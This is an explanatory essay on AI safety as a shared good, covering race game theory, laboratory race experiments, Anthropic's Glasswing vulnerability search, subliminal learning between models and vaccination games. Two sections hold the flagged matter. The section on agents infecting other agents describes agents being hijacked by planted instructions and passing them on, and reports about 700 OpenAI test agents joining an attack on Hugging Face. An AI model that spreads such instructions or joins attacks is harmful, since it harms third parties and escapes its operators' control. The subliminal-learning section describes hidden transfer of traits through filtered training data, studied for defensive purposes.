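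For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so that the limits are 0.5 and 1, and let the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. With λ = 0.75, each firm gets 0.40 if both keep pace with safety and 0.36 if both race, in units of current profit. A firm that kept pace while its rival raced would get only 0.27, so neither wants to slow down alone. But if both are keeping pace and each expects the other to respond to a breach by racing, neither wants to speed up, because its payoff would fall to 0.36. The firms can therefore be stuck in a race that both would like to end, but they can also avoid the race without a treaty.

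If the firms are level with each other but already somewhat ahead of safety, they can both stop and wait for it to catch up. If they are too far ahead, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth during a long wait and remain exposed to the danger. A pause is therefore easier to agree on early.

Faster safety progress lowers both limits and so favours restraint. If the rate of disaster is constant, fast enough safety progress rules out permanent racing. But Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that grows with the distance between the leading firm and safety, and in that case racing can continue however fast safety moves. When g is close to 1, even a firm at full speed pulls ahead of safety only slowly, so racing adds little danger as well as little growth. Suppose the rate of disaster is κ times the leading firm's distance from safety. With the figures above, racing can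 last if κ is below about 7.5 when g is 0.5, and this limit falls towards 4 as g approaches 1. So if κ is below 4, firms may keep racing even when safety research moves almost as fast as they do.

Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example with λ = 0.75, keeping pace is sustainable only if the delay before the rival reacts is shorter than the time in which a racing firm's profit would grow by about 70% if its rival stood still. Openness matters only when the danger is between the lower and upper limits, since restraint is sustainable above the upper limit whatever the delay and unsustainable below the lower limit even with full openness. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could provide this openness.

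### Would a worse catastrophe slow the race?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger makes firms more willing to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a race between two sides to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do all human mental work. In this race, the first side to deploy it wins everything, and a failure ruins both sides, whoever caused it.

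In a simplified version, deployment has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 10 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. Deploying first is worth 8 − 20 = −12, while waiting as the rival deploys is worth 0 − 20 = −20. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 20 either way, so each side rushes to deploy even though it expects a net loss from doing so. Tan calls the range of cases in which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with the size of the catastrophe. In this example, deployment has a negative expected value for any prize below 25. If each side stood to lose 1,000, that threshold would rise to 250, and both sides would still want to deploy first.

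The loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only because the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might also hold back, waiting gives both sides a chance to avoid the catastrophe. In the same example, waiting is better if the rival's chance of deploying is below 60%, or below 96% if the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal unless each side is nearly sure that the other will deploy. Tan defends the assumption that the rival will deploy by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should expect its rival to accelerate rather than try to deter it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also be in the middle of a race, but they can watch each other and stop, and the firm in second place still makes a profit.

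Tan proposes sharing the prize, so that developers lose less by coming second, and making whoever deploys liable for both sides' losses. No court could collect damages after a global catastrophe. Tan replies that a developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, so the threat of liability for survivable failures would also discourage it from risking a catastrophe.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead two rival states to stop developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing it. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that pausing removes this risk and slows a state down without putting it out of the contest.

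That last assumption accounts for much of the result, as another simplified calculation shows. Suppose two equally matched states each count a safe victory as 1, a safe defeat as 0 and a catastrophe as a loss of C. Suppose also that if one pauses and the other races, the one that pauses still wins 20% of the time.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
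| State races | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is above 1.5, a state does better to pause when its rival pauses. Above 7.5, it does better to pause even if the rival races. Between those values, each state wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do so. If a state that paused could never win, its payoff against a racing rival would be −0.15C. C would then cancel out, as it does in Tan's model, so no catastrophe would be bad enough to make pausing alone worthwhile.

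Roussel and colleagues also find that when the states are unequal, the leader sometimes pauses while the state behind races to overtake it. A joint pause is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. It is also easier when the states are somewhat unsure what it would take to build superintelligence, because neither can then be sure of winning by racing.

They think the room for a moratorium is still limited but growing, and cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people take the danger more seriously. But the model depends on how governments weigh a catastrophe against supremacy, which polls of the public don't measure. A state could plausibly value its survival many times more than a technological victory. A company has less to lose, so a result about states doesn't easily apply to the five developers.

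### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of the race game online, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The payoffs for each round were those in the first table of this section. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

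Only a player who won or tied could suffer a disaster, and that player then lost everything earned in the race. The probability of a disaster was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each player would earn 59 points on average if both were always safe, and about 61, 27 or 7 points at the three respective maximums if both were always unsafe.

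Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. They had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60% and 90%. They were somewhat more common at 10%, a condition added after the first results, although one caption in the paper says the opposite.

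The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. In the simplest analysis that included the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In a more detailed analysis, the odds were about 1.9 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice for a player who had just chosen safely and was roughly level with the rival.

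The planned analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, found a weaker effect. The odds were only 1.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent retaliation may therefore have come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these figures don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, since both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

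The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, those further ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to choose unsafely again.

Nobody in this experiment could free ride, because one player's safety never protected the other, so the results can't show whether competition or free riding matters more to companies. They suggest that when there is a prize for speed, one player's carelessness may make the other more careless too, whereas in a vaccination game it makes the other more careful.

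### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI language models and added races with three, four and five players. Before interpreting the choices, they tested whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Choices also changed when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or relabelled the answers, even though the game stayed the same.

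Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could still react quite differently to a rival's last move or to their own position. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players grew, whereas *To regulate or not* predicts that more competitors make safety harder to sustain. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because a model that fails to track who is ahead may not be reacting to the competition at all, and Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models and instructions they tested.

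### When safety pays

Speed is valuable in many industries that don't sacrifice safety for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of drug companies, which gain by reaching the market early. They think these companies most likely avoid a race to the bottom because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the seller. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same work, adds that few people would pay much for a car without working brakes, and that airlines benefit commercially from strict safety rules.

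The race game leaves little room for such pressures. In its full version, somebody may discover a team's unsafe work, but the team then loses only its income for that round. Losing its income for many later rounds as well would not change the results for a short race, because the team could still win the prize. With s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of only 1%, two safe teams would have no reason to switch to unsafe work if an unsafe winner stood to lose at least two thirds of the prize through the actions of customers or regulators.

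A rule that keeps unsafe products off the market would do more, because a careful company would no longer need to trust its rivals. OpenAI's example is the European Union's restrictions on lead in electronics. Manufacturers couldn't sell there unless they stopped using lead solder, so a company that complied had little to fear from one that didn't. In the race, if an unsafe team could never collect the prize, a safe team would win it even against an unsafe rival, so teams would gain by being safe.

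The race model also fits poorly where being first is worth little. Askell and colleagues note that a company that enters a market later can build on the leader's research and knows more about what customers and regulators want. Some studies of other industries find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their analysis, which assumes at least a moderate advantage for the leading company, as pessimistic. A race without a finish line can still meet this assumption if companies gain by staying ahead.

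They doubt that the usual pressures are strong enough for AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a complex system is safe, and the company that built it may not know either. Much of the harm could also fall on outsiders or cost more than the company could pay. Governments also have trouble regulating a technology that changes quickly and companies that can move abroad. In 2019 few rules targeted AI specifically, though laws such as the European Union's AI Act have since added some.

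The race model therefore poorly describes a company selling software to hospitals that test it, can sue over its faults and can buy from someone else. It fits better when a product poses dangers that customers can't see and that would harm people other than the customers. One company may sell both kinds of product.

Where outside pressure is weak, Askell and colleagues look for ways to make cooperation between companies more attractive. A company is more likely to be careful if:

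- it trusts its rivals to be careful too;
- it gains more when all of them are careful;
- it loses less if it is careful and they are not;
- it gains less by being careless when they are careful;
- it loses more if all of them are careless.

In the race game with a 70% risk of disaster, a team had to be 81% sure its rival would be safe before safety was the better choice. If unsafe work also carried a penalty of 10 per round, about a fifth of what a safe team earns with a safe rival, the team would need to be only 45% sure. A fairly small penalty can therefore greatly reduce the trust a team needs. At a 50% risk, the same penalty would not change the team's best choice, because with a safe rival it would still earn 66 by being unsafe, compared with 51 by being safe.

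Companies sometimes set up such arrangements themselves. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant threatened the whole industry's reputation, American nuclear companies created and funded an institute to inspect their plants. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the institute more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

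Inspections, lawsuits and lost customers take time to have an effect. Askell and colleagues argue that if one new system could put a company years ahead of its rivals, penalties that come after release might do little to deter the company. Checks before release would then matter more.

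## Does one developer's safety protect people from other developers' systems?

Competition may explain why two of the five companies skip the safety practice, but how much harm they do depends partly on what the other three achieve with their precautions. Vaccination protects people who refuse it because an infection has to pass through other people to reach them. Suppose each case of a disease would infect three others if nobody were immune. If 70% of people are immune, each case infects 0.9 others on average, and a traveller who brings the disease home starts an outbreak that averages ten cases. If 80% are immune, the average outbreak is only 2.5 cases, so an unvaccinated person is safer without having done anything.

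The three careful companies could protect the public in this way if harm from the other two companies' systems had to pass through something the three had made safe, but often it doesn't. A fraudster can use a careless company's model to write to a victim without involving any careful company's model. But AI companies also publish safety research, help repair software that everyone uses, sometimes train models on other models' output, run agents that deal with other companies' agents, and share a reputation. Any of these might let one company's precautions reduce the danger from another's systems.

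### Safety research that rivals can copy

If one company discovers how to stop a model from helping with weapons and publishes the method, its four rivals can use it without repeating the work. Only one company needs to make the discovery, as under Hirshleifer's best-shot rule. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some public goods have a "privileged group" of providers, who have enough resources and stand to gain enough that they will supply the good whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but a large AI company that needs a safety method for its own products could be in the same position. The research would then happen even if the other companies were free riding.

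However, publishing a safety method doesn't protect people from a rival's model unless the rival adopts it, just as publishing a vaccine recipe doesn't immunise anyone. To adopt the method, the rival has to retrain its model, test the result and perhaps accept a model that refuses some harmless requests.

Published research can still lead more companies to adopt the practice by lowering its cost. In the earlier example of five companies and a disaster that would harm them all, adopting alone brought a company a benefit worth 0.078 of its potential loss. The practice cost 0.11, so nobody wanted to go first. If one company's research cut the cost to 0.07, all five would adopt without waiting for one another. A cut to 0.10 would not be enough, because the first two adopters would still lose by adopting.

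Publishing safety research also carries a risk. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work makes AI systems more capable, and that some requires advanced capabilities to begin with. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product, so rivals have a commercial reason to use it, but it may also help them build more powerful systems sooner. A company worried about this might share its research only with those it trusts, which would make the research what economists call a club good, something many people can use at once but the owner can keep others from using.

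Safety research therefore supports the idea that one provider can be enough, but only for producing knowledge. That knowledge doesn't protect the public from a company that ignores it.

### Finding software flaws before attackers do

Fixing software protects people even from companies that refuse to cooperate. If a bank fixes a flaw in its software, an attacker can't exploit that flaw with any company's model.

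In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan to give the model to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. The first partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which compete with Anthropic in AI, as well as Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them and other participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anybody can read and reuse.

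The model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, it found a way to make a fake bank website look genuine. The maintainers fixed both flaws. Such fixes protect everyone who installs them, including the customers of AI companies that contributed nothing.

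A flaw has to be found and repaired only once, but an attacker can use any flaw that the defenders have missed. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and an attacker's model has a 20% chance of finding each. The chance that it finds at least one is 89%. Repairing five flaws lowers that to 67%, and repairing nine lowers it to 20%. The first repairs therefore help less than the last ones, and a project that fixes a small share of the flaws may do little to protect any one program.

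So far, Glasswing has found flaws much faster than people have repaired them. In an update to *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, and sometimes Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% were genuine, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had repaired 75 by the time of the update. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

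The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But it also accepted that the project was adding work for people who already had too much.

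By November the list had grown to 37,966 possible flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, based its count on each flaw's status in Anthropic's public register. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site that also runs an AI search for flaws, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 flaws that maintainers had published a fix for. Even that is less than 2% of the possible flaws and about an eighth of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

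Neither figure includes the flaws Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, which outsiders mostly can't see. The available evidence suggests a better record on those fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code.

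Many reports also turn out to be unimportant or wrong. Anthropic's dashboard gives the share of genuine flaws as 94%, but KIberblick points out that this covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms had checked. The results were much worse for curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and assessed 34. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had few serious flaws left to find. But Claude's severity ratings are also exaggerated elsewhere. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high in severity, while maintainers rating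 the same flaws had put only 51.3% in those categories.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been overstated. The low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

It is uncertain how much of this depended on Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws. It reported less certainty that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing had also led to far more spending on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

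If so, any of several companies could have done the search, and a second company searching the same code would add less than the first. Duplicates in Anthropic's register rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 possible flaws by October, and calls human checking the bottleneck. Anthropic began to offer projects a scanner whose findings the maintainers could check themselves, which shifts the checking to maintainers but leaves it as the bottleneck.

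Finding and repairing flaws are the two parts of a weakest-link good, because people can't repair more flaws than they have time to deal with. A rival AI company that wants to contribute would probably do more for public safety by paying maintainers than by starting another search for flaws.

Under Glasswing, Anthropic also withheld the model from the public. This couldn't protect people for long, because Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models soon. The repairs protect people for longer, but only those who install them. A repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, which is one reason researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. During that time, somebody who is slow to update may be in more danger than before, whereas vaccinating one person doesn't put others in more danger.

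Defensive work like this is the clearest case of one developer protecting people from another's systems. One provider can be enough to deal with a given flaw, but no particular number of careful AI companies makes software as a whole safe.

### Traits that pass between models

Contagion is more literal when developers train one model on text written by another model. They often do this to pass on a useful skill, but the trained model can pick up other traits too.

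In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was much more likely to choose a cat, although it had never seen the instruction or the word. They called this subliminal learning. Removing suspicious words from the training data is evidently not enough to keep a student from picking up its teacher's preferences.

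Teacher and student usually started as copies of the same model, and the effect is far weaker when they didn't. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million lists of numbers from a cat-loving version of Qwen, a Chinese model. The student based on Qwen named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The other student, based on Llama, a Meta model, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before the training.

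Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student models had in common. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the typical size of the difference among those students. All the models are versions of Pythia, a small model, except the OLMo models in the last row.

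| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than all comparison students | Typical increase among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
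| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore pass between quite different models, but they lose most of their strength. Tang and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the systems that large companies sell.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model under standing instructions that identified it as ChatGPT. Tested under the same instructions, it mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite animal, in up to 98% of its answers. When the instructions identified it as Qwen, it did so in about 1%. The trait also vanished when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights. They concluded that LoRA causes subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues found the effect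 without LoRA in one of their small models, so Nief and Fu's title seems too strong.

Tang and colleagues also found that a model's ability to pass on a trait develops separately from its ability to pick one up, so a model can be good at passing on traits but poor at picking them up. Epidemiologists similarly distinguish how infectious people are from how susceptible they are. In principle, a developer could break a chain of transmission by checking its model for unwanted traits before anyone trains another model on its output.

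There may be no long chains to break. If a trait kept 70% of its strength each time it passed between copies of one model, about a third would be left after three steps. If it kept only 3% each time it passed to a different model, less than a thousandth would be left after two steps, and the trait would die out on its own. These experiments tested single steps, so real chains could behave differently. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites two studies suggesting that ordinary text carries traits between different models more easily than numbers do.

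This channel offers at most a weak herd effect among five companies that each build their own models. If several firms build on copies of one model, the firm that supplies it can do more than any of them by keeping unwanted traits out of the original. That firm is a single provider, like the supplier in Tsoy's analysis. In either case, a careful company protects only people who use models further down the chain. Anyone who uses a careless company's model directly gets the trait at full strength.

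The traits in these experiments, such as a fondness for cats, were also harmless. The experiments show that the mechanism exists, but not how often a dangerous trait would survive the tests a company runs before release.

### Agents that infect other agents

AI agents read messages and web pages, act on them and send messages. An attacker could write instructions that make an agent do something harmful and pass the instructions on to other agents. An agent that ignored them would protect the agents it might otherwise have sent them to, much as a vaccinated person protects the people they might otherwise have infected.

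Economists have studied this problem in computer networks, where a cleaned machine can catch the same virus again. Cerdeiro (2015), in *Contagion Exposure and Protection Technology*, uses a model in which people or machines move back and forth between healthy and infected. To see the herd effect in a simple version, suppose each agent deals with one other agent every hour, contact with an infected agent passes on the infection 20% of the time, and an infected agent has a 10% chance of recovering each hour. With no protection, half of the agents are infected in the long run. If a quarter become permanently immune, the infected share of the others falls to a third. If half become immune, the infection dies out, which is the same threshold as for a disease with an R0 of 2.

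Because the population consists of agents, how many agents the adopting companies run matters more than how many companies adopt the practice. Suppose the five companies run 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all agents, and the agents mix at random. If R0 were 5, the threshold would be 80%. The three largest companies run 85% of the agents, so if they adopted the practice, the other two could free ride without putting anyone at risk from this kind of attack. Adoption by the three smallest would cover only 30%. Real agents probably don't mix at random, though, and an infection could persist among those that deal mostly with one another.

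Whether companies would pay for the protection depends on how long it lasts. Cerdeiro compares protection that a person must buy again for each contact, such as hand sanitiser, with lasting protection, such as a good vaccine. The first kind appeals most to people with few contacts, and the second appeals more to people with many. Checking every incoming message is like using sanitiser, and training an agent once to ignore suspicious instructions is like vaccinating it. If companies could only check messages, the busiest agents might go unprotected, although they would spread an infection fastest.

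Either kind of protection becomes unattractive once infections are rare, so self-interested people never quite eradicate the infection, as in Bauch and Earn's game. But Cerdeiro found that an infection can die out without outside help if protection is lost on infection, as with some anti-virus software that the owner has to reinstall after a virus gets in. Such protection lasts longer when other people's machines are clean, so each owner has more reason to buy it when others do. If too many machines are infected, however, owners give up on protection. The more contacts people have, the larger the intervention a government would need to get them past this tipping point.

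AI agents may often be in this position. An attacker who takes over an agent could switch off its safeguards, and the owner would have to restore them. If companies act before infections are common, voluntary adoption could then bring agents to herd immunity, even though it fails to do so for people.

Some behavior that looks contagious does not spread by contact. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) attributes the mass participation to discoveries that all the agents could see, not to agents prompting one another to join.

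The distinction matters for the analogy because people in a crowd also open their umbrellas together when it rains, but each is responding to the rain, so persuading half of them not to wouldn't stop the rest. Likewise, if agents respond separately to the same event, making some of them safe changes only how those agents behave. And if a user orders an agent to do harm, the harm doesn't have to pass through other agents, so making them safe can't block it. When harm does pass from agent to agent, however, this channel has a true herd effect, with a threshold and room for some free riders.

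### When one company's accident costs them all

An accident at one careless AI company could also hurt careful ones by frightening away their customers or leading to rules for the whole industry. The accident at Three Mile Island similarly threatened every American nuclear company.

Suppose that an accident at one of five companies would cost that company $500 million and each of the other four $100 million. If a safety practice cuts a company's chance of an accident from 20% to 1%, adopting it saves that company an average of $95 million and the other four a combined $76 million. If the practice costs $110 million, the company would not adopt it, even though adoption would leave the five together $61 million better off on average. The other four would benefit from contributing the missing $15 million or threatening the company with a larger penalty.

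In this example each accident does the same damage, so a company's incentive doesn't depend on how many others are careful. The result changes if the first accident leads to strict rules and later ones make little difference, because the game then resembles the earlier one in which a single disaster harms everyone. In both cases, the careful companies can't protect the industry's reputation from a company that stays careless.

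The spillover is also weaker if customers can tell the companies apart. A careful company might even gain customers from a rival's accident, and it would then have little reason to help that rival become safer.

A good reputation can spread as well. If three of five companies are careful and go years without an accident, customers and politicians may worry less about all five. This helps the other two sell untested systems, as unsafe developers do in Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model when users stop checking. The two are then free riding on the others' reputation, and the public may be less protected as a result.

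Governments sometimes act before an accident happens. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat that model and the wider growth of AI's hacking abilities as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Rules made in response would also apply to companies that had disclosed nothing about their own models. Governments may not follow this advice, but if they do, a company may hesitate to report dangerous abilities because doing so could bring new rules on itself.

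Reputation therefore protects companies, if it protects anyone, and does not protect people from another company's system. Regulation could do more by forcing the last two companies to adopt the practice. People would then be safer because no company would be free riding, but if the rules came only after an accident, some people would already have been harmed.

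## Do groups reach a threshold when members can free ride?

Repairing shared software and hardening agents against malicious instructions can also protect people from careless companies, but only if enough companies do the work. A group can settle on exactly the number of contributors it needs in the threshold game, but it usually ends up with slightly too few in the vaccination game. Researchers have tested both predictions in experiments where people play for money, and vaccination records show what parents did when their own children were at risk.

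### Buying a shield

Lim and Zhang recruited 384 students in Hong Kong for the eight-player vaccination game described earlier. To keep opinions about vaccines out of the experiment, they asked the students to imagine a village threatened by "redness" and let each buy a shield against it for 5. Everyone played 20 rounds, with new partners each time, and chose without knowing what the others would do. The four versions of the game differed in how much an infection cost and how easily it spread.

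| R0 | Loss if infected | Shields needed | Students buying (predicted) | Students buying (actual) | Groups reaching herd immunity (predicted) | Groups reaching herd immunity (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 of 8 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 8.75% |
| 2 | 40 | 4 of 8 | 52% | 55% | 68% | 78.75% |
| 4 | 16 | 6 of 8 | 68% | 60% | 50% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 80 | 6 of 8 | 89% | 74% | 95% | 66.67% |

The predictions assume that all eight students buy with the same probability and that none could gain by changing their own. Students bought more shields when infection cost more, but the increase was smaller than predicted. A quarter of them bought a shield when it was never worth the price, and another quarter went without one when an infection cost 16 times as much as the shield.

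Students who went without a shield in the last version did not free ride successfully. Given how often the others bought shields, a student without one saved 5 but had about a 24% chance of losing 80, an average loss of nearly 20. A selfish student who knew the others' habits would have bought a shield.

The groups also seem to have succeeded largely by chance. If every student had decided independently at the rates in the table, groups would have reached herd immunity in about 10%, 74%, 32% and 66% of rounds, close to the actual rates. The equilibrium in which exactly enough people contribute requires a group to sort itself into contributors and free riders, but strangers who met for one round and could not talk had no way to do that.

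Lim and Zhang conclude that compulsory vaccination is unnecessary if the benefit to each person is large enough. Their results only partly support this, since a third of the groups failed to reach herd immunity even when infection was most costly. They also write that a more contagious disease made herd immunity more likely at both levels of benefit, but the table shows that it was less likely when infection cost more. More students bought shields against the more contagious disease, but their groups needed six shields instead of four.

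Lim and Zhang later tested the straight-line risk of infection described earlier, which gives people less reason to complete the group's protection. Another 96 students played the third version with this change, which lowered the predicted success rate from 50% to 14%. As predicted, students bought fewer shields and fewer groups reached herd immunity.

### When other people have already vaccinated

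In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) put 269 American students into groups of eight to ten for 24 rounds, with each round representing a flu season. The vaccine cost 20 or 60 points and halved the risk of infection. An unvaccinated player who was infected lost between 100 and 400 points. The groups stayed the same throughout, and after each round players learned how many of their group had chosen the vaccine, so they could react to one another.

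In the first round, 67% of students chose to vaccinate. That share fell by 14 percentage points over the next two rounds, and the average for the whole game was 53%. Students were less likely to vaccinate after a round in which many others had done so. Their estimated probability of vaccinating was 19 percentage points lower after a round in which everybody else vaccinated than after one in which nobody else did.

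That is evidence of free riding, but the effect is modest. When the flu was highly contagious, the estimated chance that a student would vaccinate fell from 83% to 57%. If everyone else had vaccinated again, an unvaccinated student would have faced a risk of no more than about 3%, too small to justify even the cheaper vaccine. Some students may have vaccinated anyway because they expected others not to, or because they did not want to rely on them. Each past infection also raised a student's chance of vaccinating by about 7 percentage points, even though the rounds were independent and past infections did not affect later risk.

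People can also copy one another. In *Bandwagoning, free-riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*, a study of 1,365 British adults, Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022) told participants that a certain share of the people around them, from 10% to 95%, got the flu vaccine. Participants' intention to get vaccinated rose with the stated share up to 75%, then levelled off or even declined, though it stayed higher than among people who received no message. Vaccination may therefore be a strategic complement when coverage is low and more of a substitute when it is high. However, the study measured only intentions, and getting a flu shot takes more effort than intending to get one.

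### Paying towards a shared target

In a vaccination game, a player can buy their own protection. Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied a harder problem, in which players were safe only if their group met a target. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of their experiment, the six players in each group received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

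A player who paid an equal share of the target gave up €20 and kept €20. If the group paid nothing, each player would keep an average of €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle risk and €4 at the highest risk, which was 90%. Meeting the target was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of the groups met it.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game with 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six again had ten rounds to raise 120, now in dollars, and failure cost each player 90% of what they had left. This time players communicated before the first and sixth rounds, when each proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount. The pledges were not binding, but everyone could see each player's pledges and payments under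 a pseudonym. Nine of the ten groups that knew the target met it.

The higher success rate might have other causes, because the experiments took place years apart in different countries. But Hurlstone and colleagues also describe a more direct test by Tavoni and colleagues. For the first three rounds, a computer made three of the six players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing. All six could then choose freely, and those who had paid nothing still paid much less than the others. If players could announce their plans, groups were much more likely to avoid the loss. The players who had paid nothing promised to make up the difference, and the others trusted them.

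Communication may mainly affect people who are already willing to contribute. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, it improved the results of a similar game without changing how committed free riders behaved. Cooperative players became better at continuing to contribute when their group was behind. If AI companies are similar, talks might do more to keep three adopters from quitting than to persuade the other two to join.

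### When nobody knows the target

In the experiments so far, players knew how much was enough. Hurlstone and colleagues gave three other sets of ten groups only a range, from $0 to $240, and drew the actual target at random after the last round. Halfway through, two of these sets received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. The table compares what the groups paid in total with what would have been best for them jointly and what purely selfish players would have paid.

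| Target | Average paid | Best for the group | Selfish players | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120, known | $119 | $120 | $120 or $0 | 90% |
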